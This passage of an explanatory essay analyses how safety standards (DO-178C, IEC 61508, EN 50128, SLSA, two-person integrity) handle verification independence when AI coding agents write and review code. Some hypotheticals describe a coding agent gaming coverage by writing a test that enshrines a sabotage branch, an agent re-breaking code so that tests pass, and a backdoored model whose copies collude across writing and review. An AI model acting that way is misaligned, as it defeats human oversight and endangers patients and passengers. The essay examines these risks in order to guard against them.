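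Requiring independence therefore needs a reason to trust a second person's finding more than the author's. The reconstruction gives only an assertion from DO-248C about the potential benefits of independence, and no measurements. Many other objectives have even less support. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little about why and even less about which levels they should apply to. Pothon reports that the committee had meant to write its rationale early, to help settle debates about the text, but didn't finish it in time.

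DO-178C offers no good evidence that independence works, though that is no reason to think it doesn't. The example of Ana and Ben shows how it can work, and Sion and April's experiment, in which a fresh session of a model caught more planted faults than the builder's own tests, also suggests that it can help. But neither shows how much a second engineer adds in an avionics team. Accident records can't easily show this either, because Level A software must also meet 41 objectives that don't need independence. Comparing faults in Level B and Level C software would not isolate the effect, since Level B adds seven objectives as well as independence. A better experiment would give the same low-level requirements, with known errors, to the engineers who wrote them and to colleagues, allow both groups the same time, and count the errors each group finds.

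This gap makes it harder to judge a substitute for the second engineer. If the committee had recorded that independent reviewers find, say, a third more errors than authors do, a manufacturer could test whether an AI reviewer finds as many. Without such a figure, the best available criterion is the purpose of independence given in the discussion paper, that one misinterpretation should not affect both an item and its verification.

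### Who developed the AI's output?

Suppose Ana gives Ben's sentence to a coding agent, which writes the low-level requirements and the code. Chloe reads both and accepts them into the project. DO-178C prohibits the developer from doing the independent checks, but the developer here could be the model, Ana or Chloe.

The company that trained the model is not a plausible candidate. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, considered a similar question about tests for software tools in 2024. Its paper *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* first identifies what those tests verify, which is the tool itself. It concludes that, for tools that must meet either of the two strictest qualification levels, the tool's developers should not write the test cases. The paper is not official policy, but its method is useful here. The item under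 verification is the reverser software, and the company's staff didn't write it.

If the model counts as the developer, Ana may verify its work, because she is a person and the model wrote everything. This works fairly well if only the model misread "once" and Ana reads Ben's sentence for herself. But if she told the agent to leave the flag set after touchdown, the model would have followed her misreading, and she would then check the result against it. Treating the model as the developer would let one person's mistake into both the item and its verification, which the rule is meant to prevent.

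The alternative is to treat the model as a tool and Ana as the developer. Programs that generate code from a design offer a precedent. Pothon explains that a project may use such a generator without qualifying it as long as somebody verifies its output, and that the project's plans must describe how it will use the generator. The engineer who operates the generator is then naturally the developer. As the developer, Ana could not verify the reverser software, so Ben or Chloe would have to, and either might notice her mistake.

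But a traditional generator translates a precise design, while the agent had to decide what "once" meant. Ben might paste his sentence and the low-level requirements into a second session of the same model and ask whether they agree. He is a different person from Ana, so the check would satisfy the rule if she alone were the developer. But if the model tends to read "once" as "from then on", it could make the same mistake again. The LDRA summary recommends using different people *or* different tools for verification, so it is unclear whether different people may use the same tool. The rule's purpose suggests they shouldn't when the tool has interpreted the requirement.

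Treating Chloe as the developer makes sense when nobody gave the agent detailed instructions. If the agent works from standing orders, the person who accepts its output may be the first to consider it, and accepting it makes her responsible for it as an author would be. On this view, an engineer's ordinary review and approval of an agent's change is part of development, and the project still needs an independent verifier. But this otherwise sensible rule would let Ana verify and approve the change as though she had no part in it, even though she told the agent to leave the flag set.

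The safest interpretation is to treat all three as developers, because each could have introduced or adopted the misreading. Ben must then verify the low-level requirements by comparing them with his sentence himself, without relying on the builder's model to interpret it. This doesn't necessarily require more people than DO-178C does now. If Ana both prompts the agent and accepts its output, Ben can do the independent checks, as he could when Ana wrote everything by hand. But he will need more time for them, since Ana can now produce low-level requirements much faster than he can read them.

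A manufacturer might argue that a second session could replace Ben, because the definition allows a tool to do the equivalent of a human check. LDRA, a tool vendor with an interest in the conclusion, argues that properly qualified tools can satisfy the independence requirement without separate staff. This is convincing for a program that checks code against fixed formatting rules. But Ben's check depends on knowing what a sentence means, so an equivalent tool would have to notice Ana's mistake about as reliably as he does. DO-178C also has separate rules on when a project may rely on a tool's output.

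The regulator may struggle to tell which kind of check took place. Holloway and Graydon warn that the whole argument relies on the integrity of the project's documents, and that DO-178C does not consistently require projects to demonstrate that integrity. Ben's entry in the verification results could look the same whether he spent an hour comparing the low-level requirements with his sentence or asked the model that wrote the requirements.

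## How far removed the safety assessor must be under IEC 61508

DO-178C requires independence in dozens of separate checks, each on one item. Ben can check Ana's requirements and Chloe can check Ana's code without either of them judging whether the whole system is safe. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high, requires an assessor to make that judgement.

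### What the assessor judges

*Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from the British industry group The 61508 Association, defines a *functional safety assessment* as an evidence-based investigation to judge the functional safety a system has achieved. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when something goes wrong.

Verification shows only that the output of each phase of work meets the requirements for that phase. Validation, which IEC 61508 defines more narrowly than NASA does, shows that the finished system meets its written safety requirements. An audit checks whether people followed the right procedures. The assessor considers the evidence from all this work and also judges whether the requirements themselves are complete and strict enough.

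Suppose, in an invented example, that the specification for a reactor's software requires it to close the feed valve when the pressure exceeds 12 bar. In every test the valve closes eight seconds after the pressure passes 12 bar, so the verifier correctly reports that the software meets its specification. But the vessel can burst in five seconds. An assessor who compares the specification with the hazard analysis has a good chance of noticing the missing time limit. The 61508 Association reports that specifications often lack a required speed of response. It also cites the UK's Health and Safety Executive for the claim that specification errors caused almost half of serious hazardous incidents.

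Assessors spot-check the main documents and interview the staff, but they don't repeat all the tests. One or two people typically spend a few days preparing and one or two days on the visit, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The assessor then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Many qualified acceptances result from inadequate safety requirements, according to *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* (Nunns), an article from the engineering company ABB, which offers assessments itself.

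### Person, department or organisation

A 1997 draft of the standard's first edition, IEC (1997), defines three degrees of independence. An *independent person* is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An *independent department* is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An *independent organisation* is separate from the responsible organisations "by management and other resources".

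The assessment clause, in IEC (1997), contains two tables that set the minimum degree. For the development of the system's hardware and software, the minimum depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), the grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. For most other phases, including hazard analysis, installation and operation, it depends on how much harm could follow if the system failed when needed. The two tables have the same entries, so one table can show both:

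| SIL (for development) | Typical harm (for other phases) | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | Enough | Optional | Optional |
| 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Enough for a familiar system | Recommended for a new or complex one | Optional |
| 3 | Several deaths | Not recommended | Enough for a familiar system | Recommended for a new or complex one |
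| 4 | Very many deaths | Not recommended | Not recommended | Recommended |

In the middle two rows, either of two degrees of independence may be enough. The stricter one is more appropriate if the developers lack experience with similar designs, the design is complex or new, the technology is new, or the design features are not standardised. When the stricter degree applies, the milder one counts as "not recommended". Unless an industry standard settles the matter, the project should record why it chose one or the other. Even the strongest entries are recommendations, but a project that uses a less independent assessor than recommended should explain why in writing.

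The current edition dates from 2010 and still has both tables, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). Intertek, which sells assessments, warns that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 may not be acceptable at SIL 3. It says the grades are meant to protect against "self-confirmation bias" as well as technical error. The assessment clause in the 1997 draft does not explain the grades or estimate how many more faults a more independent assessor finds.

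### A shutdown system at SIL 3

Suppose the hazard analysis assigns SIL 3 to the reactor's pressure shutdown. For a function that rarely has to act, this means failing less than once in 1,000 demands. The same controller also stops a pump when a tank runs low, which is a SIL 1 function. The function with the highest SIL determines how independent the assessor must be, so the assessor must meet the recommendation for SIL 3.

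An independent department is enough to assess the shutdown system if the developer has built the same one 20 times from standard parts. If this is the developer's first reactor, or the design is unusually complex, the assessor should come from an independent organisation. An independent person is not enough in either case.

A firm of 12 engineers has no separate departments, so it must hire an outside assessor whether the standard calls for an independent department or an independent organization. IEC notes that some companies may have to do so even when an independent person would suffice, for instance because nobody else on the staff has the expertise.

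A large company with a separate safety division may not need to hire an outside assessor. Under IEC's note, the division can count as an independent organisation if it has the necessary skills and is separate from the developers in its management and other resources. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a US government adaptation of the standard for mines, goes further and includes a division or subsidiary in its definition of a "third party". The assessors and developers may still share a chief executive, and the assessors work for the company they assess, like the manufacturers' employees who approve aircraft designs on a regulator's behalf.

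The other table can give a different answer for the same reactor. Suppose a burst could kill hundreds of people in a nearby housing estate, but a mechanical relief valve provides most of the protection. The analysts might then assign only SIL 1 to the electronic shutdown, and an independent person could assess its software. Assessing the hazard analysis itself would still require an independent organisation, because the possible harm is in the worst category. This seems sensible, because if the analysts overestimated the valve's protection, every later check on the software would be too lenient.

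The tables apply only where an industry standard doesn't set its own rule. Chemical plants have their own standard, IEC 61511, which Nunns describes as more relaxed because the independence it requires of the assessor doesn't depend on the SIL or the consequences. He advises companies to decide at the start which standard they are following.

Distance matters partly because assessors come under pressure. Nunns warns that project teams may draw assessors into arguments about cost and deadlines. He wants a written code of conduct that lets assessors give advice only if it can't compromise their independence. The 61508 Association suggests that an assessor who meets a defensive team may need to be "less critical". That may help get people to talk, but it is riskier if the assessor has to work with the same team next year.

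### Separate roles in railway software

The 1997 draft doesn't fix how independent the verifiers must be. According to a note, that depends on factors such as the project's size and novelty, and on industry standards. EN 50128 (2011), the European standard for railway software, sets rules for each role. The designer of a component may also implement it. Under the preferred arrangement for SIL 3 and SIL 4, a second person tests the component, a third verifies it, and a fourth is the validator, who doesn't report to the project manager. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, one person may be both verifier and validator. The assessor must be independent of the project, but may work for the supplier if the safety authority agrees. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, also assigns the work by role.

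These rules are about people, so a project whose designer, tester, verifier and validator all use the same AI model still has four people in four roles. But all four may get the same wrong answer if they ask the model what a requirement means.

A list of roles makes this problem easier to address than a general requirement of independence does. For example, a railway project could record which model each role used and prohibit the verifier from relying on the designer's model.

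### Two departments, one model

Engineers already use AI to help with specifications. Lundteigen's teaching material includes a table, made with help from Microsoft's Copilot, that expands the requirement "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure" into more detailed design specifications. The expanded version names a sensor, an input channel and a valve, but neither version gives a pressure or a time limit. Those omissions are fine in a lecture on levels of detail, but an assessor on a real project would need to notice both.

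Suppose the large company's engineers write the reactor specification with a model, and its safety division then asks the same model whether anything is missing. The division may still count as an independent organisation, but like the pump's outside verifier, it may repeat the builder's mistake and not notice that the time limit is missing.

IEC already has a term for errors that coincide in this way. A *dependent failure* is one whose probability is not simply the product of the probabilities of the events that caused it. Two events A and B are dependent only if

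P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

Here A could be the engineers' omission of a time limit and B the assessor's failure to notice it. The standard applies this idea to equipment, for example when two sensors might fail from the same cause, but its definitions of independence for assessors refer only to activities, responsibilities, management and resources.

A shared model might count as a shared resource, though this stretches the phrase "management and other resources", which seems to mean things like staff and money. The argument has some force because a model that interprets specifications does the work of staff. It would apply only where the standard calls for an independent organisation, since the definitions of an independent person and an independent department don't mention resources.

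The tables can therefore rank assessors in the wrong order. Suppose the reactor specification could be assessed either by an outside firm that relies on the builder's model to find omissions, or by an engineer from the developers' own department who had no part in the project and works through the hazard analysis by hand. At SIL 3 the tables favour the firm and advise against the engineer. That is right if the main danger is that an assessor will approve a late project to keep a colleague happy, but the engineer may be the better choice if the main danger is a missing time limit.

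A more useful provision in the draft says that tools used in design or assessment, such as compilers and computer-aided design systems, should be subject to the functional safety assessment, to a degree that depends on their effect on safety. A model that both writes and reviews the specification would fall under this provision in both roles, and the assessor could ask for evidence of how often it misses its own omissions. But if the assessor uses the model too, someone else should probably judge that evidence.

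### Whether AI authorship counts as novelty

If using a coding agent made a project "new" under the tables, AI-written software would already need a more distant assessor at SIL 2 and SIL 3. It is unclear whether it does, because "novelty of technology" could cover the technology used to write the software. The phrase more naturally refers to the technology in the system, and a reactor shutdown function with agent-written software may use the same controller and valves as the previous one.

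The draft's annex on competence supports the narrower reading. It lists the novelty of "design procedures" separately from the novelty of the design, which suggests that the drafters could have mentioned procedures in the assessment clause too. But the clause describes its factors as ones that "tend" to favour the stricter degree, so the list may not be exhaustive. Sammarco and Fries added a lack of service history to their list. A cautious project would treat its first uses of a coding agent as new technology.

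Even so, the stricter degree would not fully solve the problem. It would make no difference at SIL 4, where an independent organisation is already recommended, or at SIL 1, where there is no stricter degree to choose. After five years of using coding agents, a company could also reasonably argue that the technology was no longer novel, even though its assessors might still use the same model as its engineers.

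The annex on competence may do more good than the independence requirements. It calls for people's competence to be assessed more rigorously when the design procedures are newer, and this applies to assessors as well as developers. For the reactor, the company could require an assessor who knows what kinds of errors coding agents make. The 61508 Association says that the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas nobody has addressed, and that people working outside their experience often don't know what they are missing. Even an independent assessor could easily be in that position if they had never examined an agent's work.

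There is little direct guidance on AI as a development tool. Lundteigen says the 2010 edition does not permit the use of AI. She argues that training data specify an AI system only implicitly, nobody can review its code in the usual way, its workings are hard to understand, and it may behave unpredictably. These are good objections to a model that runs inside the shutdown system and decides when to close the valve, but they are weaker against a coding agent that writes ordinary code, which people can read and test against a written specification. The concern about understanding remains if the agent writes more code than anyone can follow. Lundteigen also lists certified tools and translators as highly recommended at every SIL, so a project that used an uncertified agent might have to justify that choice.

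According to Lundteigen, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) identifies ways to use AI both to develop systems and to carry out safety functions. Work has begun on turning it into a formal standard. If that standard covers assessors, it could make the required degree of independence depend partly on whether the assessor relies on a model that also produced the work being assessed.

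## Two-person integrity and separation of duties

An assessor can recommend rejecting a reactor's shutdown system, but the tables in IEC 61508 don't stop a lone engineer from changing the trip pressure after the assessment. Two other rules cover such acts. *Two-person integrity* requires two authorised people to be present during a sensitive operation, each able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. *Separation of duties* splits a sensitive transaction into steps and forbids any one person from carrying out all of them.

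### Two people in the room

The best-known form of two-person integrity protects nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people during any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Each must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) updated the policy behind the manual but left existing rules in force until new ones replace them. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to prevent any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

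The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required each team member to hold a certificate of personal reliability, complete safety training, know the requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and be assigned to the task. Members had to step in at once if a colleague did something wrong. The Air Force counted it as a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if no tampering occurred.

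The rules restricted who could be paired. Two members with only interim reliability certificates could not form a team, and the guard who controlled entry to the area could not count as the second person inside it. The Department of Defense also does not allow anyone on a team that could reach a weapon if they have access to a category of secret information about how vulnerable weapons are to deliberate unauthorised detonation. Presumably an ordinary partner would find it too hard to tell what such a person was doing.

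The military protects cryptographic keys in a similar way. According to *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys. The keys are stored in containers with two combination locks, and no one person may have everything needed to open a container. A U.S. Air Force instruction applies the practice to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them.

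### One transaction, several people

Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping. A clerk who prepares a payment voucher may not issue the cheque for it, but may issue cheques for colleagues' vouchers. Two clerks are enough, since each can issue the cheques for the other's vouchers, much as Ana and Ben can check each other's work under DO-178C.

Clark and Wilson made separation of duties central to a model of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military policy concentrated on keeping secrets, whereas companies care more about keeping their records accurate. In their example of a purchase, a different person authorises the order, records the delivery, records the invoice and authorises payment. An employee who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived then needs help from whoever records deliveries.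 They also held that a person who certifies a program for changing such records should not be allowed to run it on real data.

NIST, the US standards institute, includes separation of duties in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). An organisation must identify the duties it needs to separate, document them and set access rights on its computers to match. For example, the staff who manage access rights should not also manage the logs that would reveal misuse. NIST says this lowers the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", which implies that people who conspire can still defeat the control.

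### What the second person is for

Independent verifiers such as NASA's analysts usually only advise. The second member of a weapons team and the employee who authorises payment have more power, because the work or payment cannot go ahead without them.

A second member also doesn't need an independent understanding of the problem. Two technicians servicing a warhead follow the same written procedure, and it helps if they interpret it identically, because each can see at once when the other departs from it. If the procedure is wrong, both will carry it out. Sharing the same interpretation is a weakness in a verifier, as with the pump that resets its counter on the clock.

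The two kinds of rule overlap. The military rules cover incorrect acts as well as unauthorised ones, and Clark and Wilson wanted to prevent error as well as fraud. A second person will often catch a skipped step or a mistyped amount. But the protection is weak when both people would make the same mistake, or when the second can't judge what the first is doing.

In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and to move the loan's principal into an internal account. Its procedure required one employee to enter the payment and two others to review it. To keep the principal inside the bank, the payment software needed the internal account in three fields. The employee who entered the payment filled in only one, and both reviewers also believed that one was enough. As a result, Citibank sent the lenders nearly $900 million. Judge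 Jesse Furman set out these facts in a February 2021 ruling.

An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022, but the dispute was about whether the lenders could keep the money. All three employees had the authority to act, and there was no suggestion of dishonesty. Two-person integrity in its military form would have required each of them to be able to detect the error, and none of them understood the software well enough. A fourth reviewer who misunderstood the software in the same way would also have missed the error.

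### Two approvals for a code change

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge new code into a project's shared copy. Many projects configure their hosting service to block the merge until someone else approves it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how well software producers protect their code against tampering. Level 4, the highest grade for source code, requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the copy from which a company builds its releases. The project had put off this requirement because it was controversial. SLSA (2025) took it up again because two-party review was the strongest control available against many kinds of source code tampering. Large companies tend to adopt it early, but a project with one maintainer can hardly comply, so it is required only at the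 top level.

SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Two trusted people must approve the final version of a change, so any later edit needs another review. They may be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. The hosting service must also clearly show reviewers what accepting the change would do. Reviews should cover at least the properties that matter for security, but need not discuss variable names.

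SLSA's *Source integrity threats* treats agreement between two trusted people as a proxy for what the software's producer intends. It puts three problems outside its scope: collusion between those two people, a change designed to look harmless, and a reviewer who approves without reading. An earlier version of the SLSA text made producers responsible for ensuring that nobody controls several accounts with review rights, since that person could approve their own change.

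A *trusted robot* is an automated program that the organisation authorises for explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. The organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from two-party review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates a project's external libraries, and bots that copy code between repositories.

GitHub, a widely used hosting service, has its own AI system, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, an engineer's approval of a pull request created by Copilot doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. Elsewhere, GitHub applies the rule specifically to the engineer who asked Copilot to create the pull request, who may approve it, but someone else must approve it too.

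Two later options let administrators reduce human involvement. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets them drop the requirement for a person's approval before automated jobs run on Copilot's changes. GitHub requires that approval by default because the jobs may have access to secrets such as access tokens. Since September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can also let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is in preview and off by default. If a project requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, an engineer's change can be merged without a second person seeing it. If the project requires two, Copilot can supply only one.

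Other designs keep people as approvers. The TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a system that turns a written request into a specification and code, runs checks and signs a record of how it produced the result. A configurable number of people must then approve the result, which prevents anyone from merging their own work and leaves evidence that the review took place.

### Who counts as the second party

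Comparing three kinds of approval shows which conditions still hold when an AI system writes the code. In this example, the pump's dose function needs a change, and Omar is the engineer responsible for it.

| Approval | Two authorised people agree | The approver can detect a bad change | Nobody controls every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar approves code that an agent wrote under his account | No, only one | Yes, if he reads and understands it | No |
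| One copy of a model approves what another copy wrote | No, there are none | In part | No |
| A colleague approves a proof that she can't read | Yes | Only if she can read what it proves | Yes |

When the agent works under Omar's account, the record correctly shows one trusted person, because Omar both gave the instructions and accepted the result. If he wanted the pump to ignore the limit for one patient, no second person would be there to stop him. The agent might refuse to write such a line, but it has no authority to block the merge. Omar may still catch the agent's mistakes by reading the code, but he is checking it as its author, so his reading is not an independent review.

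If his colleague Priya then reviews the change, the rule works as it did before AI. Omar is the uploader and Priya is the reviewer, and it doesn't matter who typed the code, because the rule is about who agrees to it. This assumes that Omar has read the change himself. Suppose instead that the agent has its own account, Omar sends it a one-line request to make the dose record faster, and Priya approves the result. Only Priya has agreed to the final code. Omar agreed only to a faster record and may not know what else the agent changed. It is safer for both of them to review the finished change, which is the other pairing SLSA permits.

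An agent that uses a developer's account may also be able to approve other people's changes, so an approval in the developer's name no longer shows that the developer looked at them. SLSA recommends attributing activity to authenticated identities. For coding agents, the natural way to do that is to give each one its own account without the right to approve changes.

Using one copy of a model to review code written by another copy fails the two-person requirement more clearly. Under SLSA, a trusted person is a human, so no trusted person has agreed to the change. Similarly, the Department of Defense's nuclear rules require certification of both personnel and software, but the two-person rule applies to people. Experiments can measure how many mistakes the second copy finds, but even a very good result would not address the concern about sabotage.

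A second copy of the same model protects against sabotage less than a second engineer does. As a hypothetical example, if one engineer in 1,000 would sabotage the pump, two engineers chosen at random would both be willing about once in a million pairs. If one model version in 1,000 carried hidden tampering that affected both writing and reviewing, a pair of copies would fail once in 1,000, as often as one copy would. Real engineers can recruit each other, so the chance that both are willing is higher than one in a million, but recruiting a colleague is risky and copies of a model don't need recruiting. Using models from two companies would reduce the risk of common tampering, but there would still be no human who had agreed to the change.

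The company could instead exempt the reviewing copy as a trusted robot, but that is a poor fit because whoever writes a model's instructions can influence what it does. If Omar directs the writing copy and also sets the reviewing copy's instructions, he controls both steps. Clark and Wilson's rule about certifying programs suggests that someone else should control the reviewer's instructions. That person would be approving changes in advance, which is reasonable for a bot that only updates libraries but much less so for a model that may have to judge any change to the pump.

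The formal conditions are easy to meet with the unreadable proof. The agent writes a new dose function and a proof of several thousand lines, Omar submits them, and Priya approves. Two authorised people have agreed, and Omar could not have merged the change alone. The hosting service can also display every changed line, since a proof is plain text. But Priya can't follow the proof, so she doesn't meet the military condition that each person must be able to detect a wrong act.

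A proof checker does part of that job. If the checker accepts a proof that the pump gives no patient more than 10 mg in any 60 minutes, Omar can't add an exception for one patient number without either making the proof fail or changing the statement. Priya can leave the proof's thousands of steps to the checker, but she has to understand the statement and confirm that the checker ran on the code that will go into the pump.

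If Priya can't read the statement either, she is in the same position as Citibank's reviewers, who saw the right account on the screen but didn't know what the field controlled. She might see "10 mg" and "hour" in the formal text and miss that the hour restarts at each new clock hour. A pump maker could guard against this by letting only people who can read the formal specification approve such changes, just as the Air Force would not let people join a team unless they knew the task's requirements.

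## Deriving tests and specifications from requirements, not from code

Even if Priya can read the statement that the agent proved, she needs to know where it came from. If the agent wrote the dose function first and then described in logic what the function does, the proof would succeed even if the function were wrong, because code is bound to satisfy a description of itself. Tests have the same weakness when their author works out the expected results from the code. DO-178C guards against this with rules about who may write certain tests and what they must write them from.

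### Who writes the tests, and from what

*RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, an unofficial English and Chinese copy of the standard, reproduces the authorship rule in the section on verification. For independence, the person who creates a set of test cases from the low-level requirements "should not be the same person who developed the associated Source Code" from those requirements. The Chinese translation beside the English mistakenly says that the two should not be *different* people, so an engineer who worked only from the translation could break the rule by following it.

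The rule applies only where an objective requires independence, so at Level C the programmer may also write these tests. It also would not stop a second engineer from copying expected results out of the code, which other provisions address. Under those provisions, engineers should develop test cases from the requirements and from the kinds of error that software development tends to introduce, and they must confirm that every test they use to measure coverage traces back to a requirement.

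This includes *robustness tests*, which feed the software abnormal inputs. Pothon explains that some teams had treated these as extras that didn't need a requirement, and that the 2011 edition added a note to correct this. For example, a tester may find that no requirement covers what the pump should do when its clock jumps back an hour at the end of summer time. The remedy is to amend the requirement, because running the code and writing down whatever happens would hide the omission.

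The standard's stated reason for this is that requirements-based testing has proved the most effective way to reveal errors, though that section gives no figures.

### Measuring what the tests missed

Engineers first write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercise. Suppose a requirement allows a pump to deliver only if its door is closed and either the air sensor reads clear or a nurse has confirmed by eye that the line contains no air. The code combines these three conditions into one decision: door closed AND (line clear OR nurse confirmed).

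Working from the requirement, a tester first writes tests 1, 2 and 4 below.

| Test | Door closed | Line clear | Nurse confirmed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deliver |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Deliver |

These three tests run every statement and produce both outcomes, but modified condition/decision coverage also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the door and have different results, so they provide that evidence for the door. No pair does so for the sensor or the nurse's confirmation. The coverage measurement therefore shows that no test covers a closed door with air in the line and no confirmation, the case in which a faulty pump would push air into a vein. The tester finds in the requirement that the pump must refuse, and adds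 test 3. Tests 1 and 3 now isolate the sensor, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the confirmation, so four of the eight possible combinations are enough.

In the strict version of the measure, the other conditions must stay the same within a pair of tests. Pothon explains that the 2011 edition also officially accepts pairs in which other conditions change, if those changes can't have affected the outcome. This helps when the same variable appears twice in a decision, so engineers can't vary one appearance without the other. For the pump, a test with the door open, air in the line and a nurse's confirmation could replace test 2. The sensor reading and the confirmation both differ from test 1, but either combination would permit delivery, so only the door can explain the refusal.

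DO-178C lists four possible explanations for code that the tests never ran. The tests may be incomplete, as here. A requirement may be missing or inadequate, in which case engineers correct it and then add tests. The code may have no purpose, in which case they remove it. Or the code may be meant for another configuration of the product, in which case they must either test it in that configuration or show that it can't run by accident.

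Asking why code went untested can uncover deliberate wrongdoing. If a malicious builder has made the dose function ignore the limit for one patient number, ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it, but the coverage report will show a branch that never ran, and no requirement will account for it. If a manager tells a coding agent to raise coverage to 100%, though, the agent may read the branch, write a test that uses the patient number, and record an unlimited dose as the expected result. The report would then no longer show the gap, which was the best clue to the sabotage.

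People can inflate coverage too. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes a sales pitch for measuring coverage while the system starts up, which may cover half the code before any test has checked anything. He thinks the engineers who approve such evidence for the FAA should reject it. At Level A, his company reruns the tests it wrote from the low-level requirements and measures coverage only from those runs.

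### Where the expected result comes from

Suppose the programmer left out the brackets and wrote "door closed AND line clear OR nurse confirmed". Most programming languages evaluate AND before OR, so a nurse's confirmation starts the pump even with the door open. The four tests in the table all pass on this code and give it full coverage. The alternative to test 2, with the door open and the confirmation present, exposes the error, because under the requirement the pump should refuse, but it delivers. But a tester who got the expected result by reading the code would write "deliver", and the test would pass.

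A test fails only if the program's output differs from the expected result. If the tester works out the expected result from the code, the output will match it whether or not the code is correct, unless the tester makes a mistake. A pass on such a test is therefore no evidence that the code is correct.

The most disputable assumption is that the tester has only the code to go on. This is true of a tool that runs the program and stores the output as the expected result. But a person who reads the pump's code also knows something about pumps, and may question code that lets one run with its door open. A language model has picked up similar knowledge in training. So for people and models, the code influences the expected result without fully determining it, and experiments are needed to measure how strong that influence is.

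A more practical objection is that tests drawn from the code catch later changes. In the earlier battery example, a test that recorded the function's original behaviour across a battery change would have failed as soon as the colleague moved the dose record. Programmers call this regression testing, and models seem good at it. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) examined regression testing at the time of the fix for 29 real bugs from the history of Python projects. Tests from a model that could look up related context caught 69% of the bugs (about 20), and human-written tests caught 17.2% (five). The human tests were general-purpose, so the comparison favours the model, but the result is still a good reason to generate tests from the code.

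The objection doesn't affect the rule for the first version of a function. A test derived from the code can show that the behaviour hasn't changed since someone recorded it, which is useful only if the behaviour was correct then. If the brackets were already missing, the test will fail when someone restores them, and an agent whose task ends once the tests pass may then remove them again. A pump maker can avoid this by keeping tests derived from code separate from tests derived from requirements, and by accepting a recorded result as evidence of correctness only after someone has compared it with the requirement.

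### What models write when they can see the code

Researchers suspected for some time that faulty code misleads models that write tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reviews the earlier work. Mathews and colleagues argued that buggy code can make its own bugs harder to detect. He and colleagues found that when a model alternates between writing code and writing tests, tests based on faulty code can reinforce the code's flaws. Huang and colleagues tried to measure the effect but counted every test that passed on faulty code as misled. Zhao and colleagues found that over 90% of such tests also pass on the corrected code, because a faulty program works correctly on most inputs.

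They therefore ran every test on both versions. They used 318 Java methods containing 233 real defects from 17 open-source projects, and 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. A test exposes the bug if it fails on the faulty method and passes on the corrected one. It requires the bug if it does the opposite. For instance, one faulty method for comparing text reported that "abc" differed from "abc" when the two were stored as different kinds of Java object. Given that code, a model wrote a test that expected the same wrong answer.

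Each model also wrote tests from a description of what the method was meant to do, which it had itself inferred from the faulty code. The average results were as follows:

| What the model saw | Tests that exposed the bug | Tests that demanded the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected method | 8.51% | 0.46% |
| Faulty method | 2.98% | 3.84% |
| Faulty method and the inferred description | 3.17% | 3.80% |
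| Inferred description only | 4.50% | 2.69% |
| Neither | 2.52% | 1.62% |

When models saw the faulty method, the share of their tests that exposed the bug was about a third of what it was when they saw the corrected method, and they wrote eight times as many tests that passed only if the bug was present. Adding the description made little difference when they could still see the code. The average model caught the bug in 45 of the 318 methods when it saw the faulty code, fewer than the 55 when it saw neither the code nor the description and had to rely on the method's name and surroundings. With only the description, it caught the bug in 73.

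More capable models may not solve this. Models that wrote a larger share of bug-exposing tests from corrected code also tended to write a larger share of tests that require the bug from faulty code (a correlation of 0.72). Versions that reason step by step before answering wrote such tests 4.61% of the time, compared with 2.94% for the others. This is plausibly because a model that follows code accurately also follows its mistakes accurately. Most of these models were from 2025, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the strongest ones now.

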